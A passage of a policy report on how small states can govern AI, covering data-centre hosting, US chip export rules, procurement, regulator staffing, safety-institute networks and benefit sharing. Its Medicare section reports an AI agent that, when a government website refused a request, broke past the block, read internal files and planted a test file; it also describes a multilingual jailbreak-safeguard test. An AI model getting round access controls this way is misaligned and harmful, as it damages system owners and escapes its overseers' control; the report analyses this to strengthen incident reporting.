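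These decisions determined how many data centres Ireland would have and where, but none concerned what the chips compute. Norway requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that states hosting chips used for training could go further and demand an audit of the algorithms and data before a training run begins. Enforcing such a rule would require specialists, and State B has few.

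Host states may prefer not to use their power to tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland spent eight years fighting the order in court, on Apple's side, and lost. The government objected on legal principle, but it also depended on a few American companies for much of its corporate tax and did not want to drive them away.

Shutting down a data centre is the host state's strongest power, but also its crudest. If State B cuts the electricity to stop a dangerous training run, its own hospitals may lose access to records stored in the same building. The shutdown might also only interrupt the run, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and could resume from the latest copy in another country.

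### What gets in a host's way

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and Ireland told the American courts that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. An American law therefore settled the dispute, even though the servers were on Irish territory. According to the House of Lords Library, French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, and he said no.

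The operator can also run a site remotely. Its engineers can update the software, lock out a customer or stop a service without anyone in State B touching a machine.

Many investment contracts and treaties allow a company to seek compensation from international arbitrators when a new law harms its business, so changing the rules after the company has built can be costly. Philip Morris brought such a claim against Uruguay, a country of about 3.4 million people, over its tobacco packaging rules. Uruguay won in 2016, after six years. Its defence cost about $10 million, and the arbitrators ordered Philip Morris to repay $7 million of that. State B would have a fair chance of defending a reasonable safety rule if it could afford the lawyers.

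A company can't move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one elsewhere. In 2015 Apple announced similar data centres in Ireland and Denmark. Apple abandoned the Irish one in 2018, after local objections had held it up for three years, while the Danish one went ahead. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so an owner who dislikes State B's rules can stop replacing them.

### The United Arab Emirates and its chips

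The United Arab Emirates is slightly too large to count as a small state in this report. It is much richer than most hosts and has its own large AI company, G42, which the president's brother controls. Yet its chip supply depends on an American rule that could change within months.

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the list of Washington's closest partners in export control. Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 can buy the most advanced AI chips without a licence, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can import them for their own projects. Despite the UAE's new status, other buyers in the country still need a licence for these chips.

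G42 and Core42 will lose their approval in early April 2027 if they "fail to become U.S. companies" and do not obtain a renewal, according to the rule quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Nobody outside the US government seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned.

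To get even these terms, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes in the American war against Iran and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. State B could not offer Washington anything comparable to what the UAE gave, so it should expect terms closer to the Saudi ones, or worse.

American rules also affect whom a host can serve. Wise, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, explains that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in a group of restricted countries, including China, wherever those companies operate. State B could therefore welcome a Chinese cloud company but be unable to provide it with a data centre equipped with Nvidia's best chips.

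### Should State B inspect?

Suppose State B hears a rumour that a foreign-owned data centre is hiding a training run that a treaty forbids. The facility brings State B $50 million a year, and its owner would probably stay another five years, so losing it now would cost $250 million. An unannounced inspection would make the owner 10 percentage points more likely to leave, an expected cost of $25 million.

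The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rumour is true, and its inspectors would find a hidden run half the time. If another country exposed the run first, treaty members would stop selling chips to State B, which would cost it a further $300 million. The inspection therefore saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $15 million. A government that considered only money would not inspect.

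Now suppose the treaty requires every host to carry out these inspections. The owner would gain little by moving, so an inspection might raise the chance of its leaving by only 2 percentage points. State B's expected cost falls to $5 million, so it inspects. A duty shared by all hosts can strengthen a small host against a large company, even though it takes away some of the host's freedom to decide.

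The calculation leaves out the danger that a forbidden system would pose to people in other countries. Those countries would benefit from an inspection too, so they have a reason to help pay for it. They could also lend State B an engineer who can work out what the chips are computing.

State B could improve its position further by writing a right of inspection into the lease before construction. An owner that had agreed to yearly inspections would have less reason to leave after one, and a weaker claim for compensation.

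### A host's consent in a frontier AI agreement

If a treaty covered the foreign sites of American companies, those in State B would be subject to inspection even if State B had no developer of its own. The United States would need State B's consent least, because it can order the operator to produce records from the site. Richardson and colleagues see this as a way for the United States to regulate chips it has already allowed to be exported. China and an international inspectorate have no such authority over the operator, so they would need State B's permission to enter.

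The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Some of the American missiles were in Belgium, which had just under ten million people, and in Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. None of these five countries was a party to the treaty, so the United States made a separate agreement with them to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. But all five governments supported the treaty, so none had much to gain by threatening to block it.

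State B's bargaining power would depend on how easily others could do without it. If it hosted 1 per cent of a developer's chips, the developer could move the work, but a group of hosts with 20 per cent would be much harder to replace. The group could ask for copies of all findings about sites on its members' territory, and for a promise that suppliers will not cut off chips while a host is admitting inspectors. That promise would address the weakness that the UAE's terms expose. Hosts would do best to ask before ratifying, since under the draft by Scher and colleagues the founders would by default refuse to sell chips to any state that stayed out.

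The host state's consent would not always be enough to let inspectors into a data centre. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. The copies protect Estonia if someone destroys its servers at home. Applied to large chip clusters, the same arrangement would let one state conduct a training run on another's territory, in a facility that neither the host nor an inspector could enter without the first state's approval. An AI treaty should limit such immunity to facilities too small for such a run.

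### Does buying "sovereign AI" restore control?

American technology companies now sell governments products they describe as sovereign. Meinhardt and colleagues compared the main ones and found that what a buyer gains varies widely.

| Product | What the buyer gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud run by the American company, with added controls | Local storage, and encryption keys that the buyer can hold | Freedom from American legal demands |
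| Cloud run by a local partner | A local operator under local law | Independence from the American company's technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Service that can continue if the outside link fails | Its own source of hardware |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Local chips and tools for building models | A cheap way to change supplier |
| OpenAI for Countries | Adapted models, sometimes on local servers | The right to inspect or change the underlying model |

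The products return some control over data and operations to the buyer, but none of them gives control over chip supply. A contract may not even guarantee that the product arrives. OpenAI shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain and has begun to distance itself from one in Norway. A buyer can also ask for more control in some uses than in others. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act does this with four tiers, which demand more European ownership and localisation for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* A small state that took this approach might keep its health records in a disconnected cloud and run its tourism chatbot wherever it is cheapest.

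Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions under which American and British companies once produced oil in the Middle East. A concession gave a company exclusive rights over land, so foreigners controlled the host's most valuable industry even though the host was legally sovereign. Yew and colleagues worry that companies selling sovereignty can define it in their own interest, and they recommend measuring how much technology and skill a deal transfers to the host.

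Oil states eventually took control of their oil industries. Kuwait, with about a million people, completed the takeover of its main oil company in 1975. Its oil was still in the ground afterwards, and buyers still had to come to Kuwait for it. If State B seized a data centre, it would own chips that lose most of their value within a few years, and the United States could refuse to sell it new ones. Yew and colleagues acknowledge a related difference, that oil companies came to obtain a resource while AI companies offer to supply one. State B's closest equivalents to oil are its cheap electricity and cool climate, which it already owns and can charge more for without seizing a data centre.

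### The case for managed dependence

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and electricity to chips, models and skilled staff. They instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, fixes the weaknesses it can afford to fix, uses several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it move its data and software between them.

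The report comes from the Brookings Institution and CEPS, a Brussels research institute. Both receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would profit if governments gave up on building alternatives. The report discloses this and says that donations did not influence its findings. Its main conclusion also has support that does not depend on trusting the donors, since even the UAE, which is very wealthy and has its own AI company, relies on American chips. For a country of five million, trying to build everything would probably use up money that could have paid for teachers or a competent regulator.

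"Interdependence" overstates State B's leverage, because losing it as a customer would barely affect Nvidia. Using several suppliers also protects a country less than it seems to. A country can switch between Amazon, Google and Microsoft if one raises its prices, but all three must obey the US government. A Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but might jeopardise the country's access to chips, because the United States considers ties with China when it decides who may buy them. G42 has divested from the Chinese company Huawei.

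A country can accept dependence more easily if it could manage without its supplier for a while. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on the Portulans Institute's website, argues that countries without frontier AI should pool a small amount of computing power for this purpose. If a government has no fallback, a company may ignore its rules when they matter most, because both sides know the government cannot do without the service. The fallback does not need to match frontier models. State B could keep an older, openly available model on its own servers, good enough to handle the tax office's correspondence for a few months.

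State B should also keep copies of its data abroad, as Estonia does. Two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. State B can make the owner of the next data centre pay for a backup in another country, provided it asks before approving the grid connection.

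## Can a small state regulate AI systems built abroad?

State B can inspect the data centres on its territory, but many of the AI systems its citizens use run in other countries, where its officials can't inspect them. Its parliament can still legislate about these systems, because international law generally lets a state regulate conduct that harms people on its territory, even when the company responsible is elsewhere. It could ban a chatbot, require a safety test before sale, or fine the developer.

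Collecting the fine is harder, since a state's officers have no powers abroad. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI at least €20 million. Clearview is an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. It has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. The regulators have struggled to collect any of the fines.

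A foreign developer has a reason to obey a country's rules if it wants to keep selling there. The government also needs staff who can judge whether a system is safe, and those staff need enough access to test it. Few small states have a market that developers want to keep, qualified staff and enough access.

### How rules spread from a large market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how the EU regulates companies far outside Europe without negotiating with anyone. A company has to meet EU rules to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million fairly rich people. If making a separate product for Europe costs more than making one product to the strictest standard, the company sells the European version everywhere. For example, EU law required new phones to use a common charging socket from the end of 2024, and Apple changed its iPhones worldwide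 a year early.

Bradford lists five conditions for this effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the government must want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it difficult or expensive to treat one market differently from the rest. Other governments may then copy the EU's law, sometimes because companies that already comply with it urge them to.

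AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a European rule about training could spread to other countries. But a developer can easily add a filter or withhold a feature in a single country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

A small state can have a capable regulator and strict rules, but it can't create a large domestic market. Suppose a government requires its own safety test that costs a developer $2 million a year, regardless of the country's size. The figures below are invented.

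| | People | Developer's yearly profit per person | Total profit before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5 million | $10 | $50 million |
| State C | 100,000 | $1 | $100,000 |
| Ten states like State C | 1 million | $1 | $1 million |
| A large poor country | 200 million | $1 | $200 million |

The developer would pay for the test in State A and in the large poor country, but it would withdraw from State C. Poverty is only part of State C's problem. Even if its people were as rich as State A's, they would bring the developer only $1 million. Ten such islands acting together would also bring in too little to cover the cost of the test.

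The islands would do better to accept a test the developer has already done for the EU and ask only for a local filing that costs $50,000. State C would then be worth serving even on its own. A small state can therefore have strict rules, as long as they are close to rules developers already follow elsewhere.

Some small states regulate with the help of a larger market. Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads investigations for the whole EU. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected that summer. An Irish law without the EU behind it would probably have put much less pressure on X.

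Singapore has some leverage because companies use it as a regional base. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) describes investments there by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Huawei. These companies have staff and property in the city that its courts can act against. State C has no such offices, so a developer could ignore its fine, as Clearview has ignored larger ones.

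### What a small state can still control

A government can decide what its own offices buy, however small its market. This may matter more than a national AI law. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a study by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), found that many of the most consequential decisions about AI are made in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, often by civil servants without clear guidance. Officials in Trinidad and Tobago told UNDP that procurement let them set conditions before parliament had passed any law on AI.

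A purchase contract can require the supplier to report security incidents within a day, keep records of the system's decisions, and let the government test the product before it goes into use. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, also calls for advance notice and fairness tests for any model change that would affect who qualifies for a public service. Without such a clause, a company could change who receives a disability payment by updating its software, and the ministry might learn of it from complaints.

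A small state may struggle to get the clause. Shareef points out that a small state buying a digital identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that its contract is "a rounding error to a global supplier". Its officials may also not know what to ask for. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warn in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that a government without its own experts cannot negotiate confidently with frontier developers, and may end up leaving its lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies.

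Through liability law, a state can hold someone within reach of its courts responsible for harm. If a hospital in State C uses a foreign AI system that harms a patient, the patient can sue the hospital, which has a building and a bank account in the country. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A hospital that expects such claims has a reason to demand guarantees from the developer.

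The drawback is that the hospital may pay for a fault it could not have found. If the developer refuses to give guarantees, a cautious hospital might avoid AI altogether, even where it would have helped patients. EU product liability law shares the risk better by letting injured people claim from the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Small states could copy that rule, but it helps only if the product has a local importer, and there is none when a doctor opens a foreign chatbot in a web browser.

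Governments have the most control in sectors that require a licence. A bank supervisor can forbid a bank to use an untested AI system to approve loans, and can withdraw the bank's licence if it disobeys. The supervisor needs no power over the developer, because the bank has to pass the requirement on or find another supplier.

The Cayman Islands, a British territory with 89,000 people, is taking this approach. Its digital strategy taskforce wants to train the existing financial regulator and the ombudsman's office to handle AI. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the taskforce's AI work, writes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that a separate AI regulator would make no sense for a place that size. The *AI Playbook for Small States* likewise suggests that governments start with existing laws, such as those on personal data, and look for gaps. New Zealand's privacy commissioner did this in 2023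 by publishing guidance on how each of the thirteen principles in the country's privacy law applies to AI.

Small states have a similar opportunity in health care. The playbook describes a Rwandan service in which AI-assisted chatbots suggest questions for call-centre nurses to ask, so that urgent cases get attention sooner. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so the service could do a lot of good, but a wrong answer could delay treatment. Rwanda adapted an international framework for health chatbots when it launched the service. It could set conditions for using the underlying model in a clinic without knowing how the model was trained.

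### Do regulators have the staff?

Shareef reports that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical employees, compared with hundreds in Europe. Good surveys of AI regulators are scarce, and the two studies that deal most directly with small states rely mainly on what officials and other participants told their organisers.

The officials who contributed to the playbook also asked for shared frameworks, testing tools and a better understanding of how other countries regulate. The playbook's examples of national policies are useful to a ministry looking for ideas, but they come from governments describing their own programmes, and few include any measure of success.

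UNDP's study draws on workshops, meetings and visits in eleven countries and territories in its AI trust and safety programme. It does not rank them or recommend a single model of regulation. The participants may not be typical, because they had already sought or accepted UNDP's help. Workshops also can't establish how common a problem is, but they are better for finding problems that a national strategy would leave out, such as an employee using an unapproved chatbot.

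Staff shortages are also worse when several offices share the same job. In Trinidad and Tobago, which has about 1.4 million people, UNDP found that oversight of AI was spread across several institutions, which made coordination difficult. It found a similar problem in Rwanda, a much larger country, where work described in UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* revealed a need for clearer arrangements about who handles AI risks and when to escalate them. Hiring another engineer would not solve this administrative problem.

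Singapore offers small states some practical help. It has two free testing toolkits, AI Verify for older kinds of AI and Project Moonshot for systems that generate text. Each combines several tests, so a regulator does not have to write its own. Singapore also runs one-week digital policy courses, and more than 25 countries had sent officials to them by September 2024. In a week, officials can learn what to ask a vendor, but not how to look for dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

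Small EU members have more substantial support. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Malta, with fewer than 600,000 people, therefore does not need its own team of frontier model evaluators. If a Maltese regulator is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get the information it needs about the model inside it, the regulator can ask the Office for help.

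Malta still has to supervise how local employers, schools and banks use AI, and EU governments have struggled even to prepare for this work. Deasey-Weinstein notes that many members missed the deadline for appointing the responsible authorities, and that only 8 of the 27 had named a single point of contact. She concludes that countries with far fewer resources should be wary of copying the Act. State C could translate the text in a few weeks, but that would not give it an institution like the EU's AI Office.

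### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments with AI safety institutes share some of their technical work through a network they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, according to the UK government, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

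Singapore is the only small state among them and one of the most active members. Kenya is the only African member. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, Singapore's institute had written a paper on how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it. The distinction helps a small regulator. A hospital's chatbot, for example, consists of a model, the hospital's own documents, and instructions about what it may discuss. State C's health ministry could ask this chatbot a few hundred realistic questions and have a doctor mark the answers, without learning anything secret about the model.

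France's institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, money or expertise first establish what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with simple tests. State C's officials could leave tests for weapons knowledge to Britain and use their few days to check whether a tax chatbot gives correct advice about their own tax law.

Kenya's most visible contribution was to a joint exercise in 2025 that included every member except the United States. Singapore led the exercise, which examined whether AI models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and Swahili. Some prompts asked for help committing crimes, invading someone's privacy or copying protected work, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.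 Two models answered the prompts, and both an AI system and human reviewers graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader when compared with the human reviewers. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in Swahili, and even weaker evidence of how it will behave in a Pacific language with a few thousand speakers. The exercise covered only two models, but it showed differences that developers' own English tests could easily miss.

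Both models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them without the developers' permission. A joint test of the most advanced closed models would be harder to arrange. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out plans for shared research and testing in line with each member's mandate, but membership gave no member a legal right to see a model before release.

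Some members get early access, but they obtain it separately. The British and American institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024 because Anthropic agreed to let them. A developer has good reasons to admit a large, well-equipped institute, which may find flaws that the developer's own staff missed. It has less reason to admit the tenth or twentieth institute, because every extra tester takes up engineers' time and adds some risk of a leak. The EU can legally demand access, but mainly to models already on the European market. Neither route gives State C anything directly, so it would depend on what the testers chose to publish.

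### The Medicare case

Tests before release would not have prevented one of the best-documented incidents of 2026. On 18 June an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the website refused a request for some information, the agent found a way round the block.

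According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was outdated and held no personal records. But a more sensitive system might have had the same weakness.

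Emails that the government gave to parliament in November show how the news travelled from OpenAI to the prime minister's office. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company wrote to the Australian government on 10 September, after another 29 days, and attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public address for security tip-offs. Nobody noticed it until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

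The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. For the first 83 days, the Australian government did not know about it, even though it has a national signals intelligence agency and a cybersecurity team that works around the clock. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. An earlier audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had found that the agency responsible for the portal was not well placed to keep its services running or recover after a serious cyber incident.

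Suppose the agent had broken into State C's tax website instead. Until 10 September, State C would have known exactly as much as Australia did. It might then have received an email, if it had a public address for such warnings that OpenAI could find. If one of its three officials was on leave and another was at a conference, nobody might have opened the email for a week or more.

They could not have told whether the email was accurate just by reading it. Australia's security staff investigated for several days with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. State C would have had to hire somebody, ask a neighbour for help, or take OpenAI's word for what its agent had done. OpenAI offered Australia a briefing and evidence, but an official needs some training to judge either. After nearly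 three months, State C's server might also have deleted its records of where the agent had been.

Even Australia's first public account needed correcting. In September Marles said the agents' visits to three other government-related websites appeared to be "entirely normal". The later documents show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to Medicare. State C might never have discovered such a mistake, because it could not have afforded a second investigation.

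Albanese could also complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threaten new laws that the company would take seriously. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Recommendation 3 is that Australia should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

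OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring such reports, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz noted. Their support makes a law more likely, though they may prefer a longer deadline or a narrower definition of an incident than Australia wants. An Australian law might do little for State C if it required companies to report only to the Australian government.

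### Sharing the work

Small states could benefit if developers had a duty to report incidents, or if states shared evaluators, recognised one another's tests or bought AI systems together. The Medicare case is a useful check on all four measures because Australia had not bought the agent, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models.

| Measure | What it could have changed | What State C would have to supply | Main weakness |
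|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warning up to 26 days earlier | An address that somebody checks | The developer must first notice the incident |
| Shared evaluators | An independent account of what the agent did | A fee and access to its server | They need the developer's records too |
| Recognition of tests | Very little | A law that accepts foreign results | The tests may miss local languages and uses |
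| Joint procurement | Nothing directly | Agreement to buy the same system | It covers only suppliers |

The figure of 26 days assumes a 72-hour deadline that began when OpenAI recorded the incident, which would have required the company to report by 15 August. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, and OpenAI found the break-in only because it had begun a wide review of its agents' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face in July. A reporting law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents, because otherwise a company could avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

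State C cannot easily enforce such a law against a company with no local office, but the developer's home country can. Nuclear safety provides a good precedent. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive particles from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others that may be affected by a nuclear accident on its territory. A frontier AI agreement could put the same duty on the United States and China when a developer on their territory causes an incident abroad. State C would then have a right to a warning even if its market were small.

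Governments usually hear about the kinds of accidents the convention covers, but the US government might not have known about the Medicare break-in either. The treaty would have to require developers to report to their own governments first, and those governments to pass the warning on within hours.

Shared evaluators would help states respond to the warning. Ten islands could share two or three on-call specialists to examine a damaged server, question the developer and explain the answers to ministers. The same people could test products before a government bought them. The Finnish-Norwegian Call asked for trusted evaluation in every region, and Shareef proposes regional technical bodies because he does not expect any island nation of a few hundred thousand people ever to audit a frontier model alone. A shared team would be more likely to get access than ten separate offices, because the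 developer would have to brief it only once. It would also need rules on what to publish. Canada's institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

Recognising foreign tests is the cheapest way to regulate ordinary products. Caribbean countries do something similar with medicines. A regional office checks whether a medicine is the same as one that a trusted foreign regulator has approved, then advises its members, which make the final decision. This saves each country from repeating the laboratory work, which it could not afford.

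AI test results are less transferable between countries. A pill has the same ingredients in Barbados as in Canada, but a model may respond differently in another language, and its developer can update it the day after a test. The network's first guide to good practice, completed in 2026, should make results from different institutes easier to compare. State C could accept a British result on cyberattacks and add a small test in its own language. It would have to repeat that test after major updates, so it would need the advance notice that Shareef wants in contracts.

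Joint procurement would make that notice easier to obtain. Eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since the 1980s and have paid much less for them as a result. If ten governments each have $500,000 to spend on a digital identity system, a joint contract is worth $5 million. That may still be a small sum to a global supplier, but it could pay for an experienced lawyer and a proper security test, which each government might not buy on its own. Shareef suggests organising this through existing groups such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum, but it is only a proposal so far.

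The governments would have to agree on what to buy, though their laws and existing computers may differ. They would also depend on the same supplier, so a single fault or price rise could affect all ten countries at once. This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers tourists' questions, but a contract for an identity system should let each government take its data elsewhere and keep a copy of the software in case the supplier withdraws.

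State C could start with contract clauses and a rule that accepts foreign tests, since both need little more than legal drafting. Shared evaluators would take longer because they need funding. In the meantime, State C could publish an address for security warnings and have a regional incident desk check the messages every few hours, including weekends.

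## How could a small state secure a share of the benefits?

State C, the poor island state, cannot afford shared evaluators or a night-time incident desk. A frontier AI treaty could provide some of the money as part of a wider bargain in which the states that build advanced AI share its benefits with those that do not. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as any effort to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits.

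They sort the motives for sharing AI into three groups. The first is economic, since AI could raise incomes in poorer countries and help compensate workers who lose their jobs to it. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. This is close to the claim to positive sovereignty. The third is geopolitical, since a leading power might share AI to win diplomatic support, gain customers or persuade other states to accept safety rules.

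A small state needs to know why its provider is sharing benefits. A government that wants to reduce poverty would help State C before State A, the rich city-state. A government that wants allies might prefer State B, which has land and electricity to offer, and might stop sharing once it no longer needed the alliance.

### What could other states share?

A provider can share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money. The resources include computing power, technical training, data, and information about how developers train their models. Of the three options, resources require the most from the recipient, because each is of limited use without the others. Chips, for example, would do little for a country with no engineers. The provider could pay for cloud computing instead, so that State C would not have to run a data centre, but the provider could easily withdraw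 that support. Technical training is cheaper, but the people trained can leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

Access can mean subsidised subscriptions, lower prices for poorer countries, or models that anyone can download. Users also need devices, a connection and enough skill to judge the answers. Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on clinics if it needs them more than AI. The state needs no AI skills to use the money, but it does need an institution that can receive it, spend it sensibly and account for it.

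These options can produce four different benefits, and a promise of one does not guarantee the others.

| Benefit | Example in State C | What State C would need |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a system | Teachers plan lessons with a foreign chatbot | Electricity, internet, devices and basic skills |
| Ability to adapt it | A developer adjusts a downloadable model to the local language | An engineer, local data and some computing power |
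| Income | The treasury receives a yearly payment | An institution that can manage the money |
| Protection | The hospital hears about a new kind of AI-assisted attack | Somebody to read the warning and act on it |

Anguilla, a British territory with about 16,000 people, earns income from AI without developing the technology. Its internet addresses end in ".ai", and in 2023 companies that wanted such addresses paid it about $32 million, more than a fifth of the government's revenue. The money came from a right Anguilla already held, so it did not depend on anybody's generosity. Few other small places will hold such a valuable right by chance.

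Protection against attacks may be the easiest benefit for a small state to obtain. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing defensive tools can also help the provider, because an attack that one country stops cannot spread from there to others. The United States already shares data about objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because satellite collisions harm everyone.

### Why might access bring so little?

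About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent were online in 2023, and one study found that 47 per cent of city residents had access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. Free chatbot accounts would therefore mostly help people who are already better off.

A single accident can also cut an island off from the internet. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable, and the repair took about five weeks. If Tonga's hospitals had relied on a model running overseas, they could have lost it during the emergency. A fallback model on a local server, like the one State B could keep for its tax office, would have kept working while it had power, but somebody on the island would have had to maintain it.

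Price is a barrier to using AI, but it may shrink. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But free versions exist, and the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly.

Language is a harder problem for very small countries. Leading models work best in English, and a Pacific language with a few thousand speakers may have too little written text for a model to learn it well. It is possible to collect more data, as the AI company Cohere did for dozens of neglected languages in its Aya project. Companies have little commercial reason to do this for State C, so it would be a good use of shared money. Speakers should also have a say in how others use recordings of their language, as Māori groups in New Zealand have argued about data concerning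 their own people.

A more basic objection is that benefit sharing may be redundant. Companies already sell AI almost everywhere, and in January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN members and parts of Ukraine. A treaty might therefore promise State C "access" that it already had. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading power could restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The treaties that would deny chips to non-parties carry the same risk. State C would do better to count as a benefit only what the market would not supply, such as language data, a trained official or a second cable.

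### Four earlier promises

States have promised to share the benefits of a technology or a resource before. The table compares four cases.

| Regime | What states pledged | Who controls the money or goods | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | Donors choose how much to give, and the IAEA runs projects | Modest but steady help for about 150 countries and territories |
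| Montreal Protocol | Extra time, and payment of agreed extra costs | A committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries | More than $4 billion, and an almost complete phase-out of the main chemicals |
| Deep-seabed mining | A share of the revenue | The International Seabed Authority | Training and exploration sites, but no mining revenue |
| Pandemic Agreement | A share of vaccines, medicines and tests | Manufacturers, under contracts with the World Health Organization (WHO) | Nothing yet |

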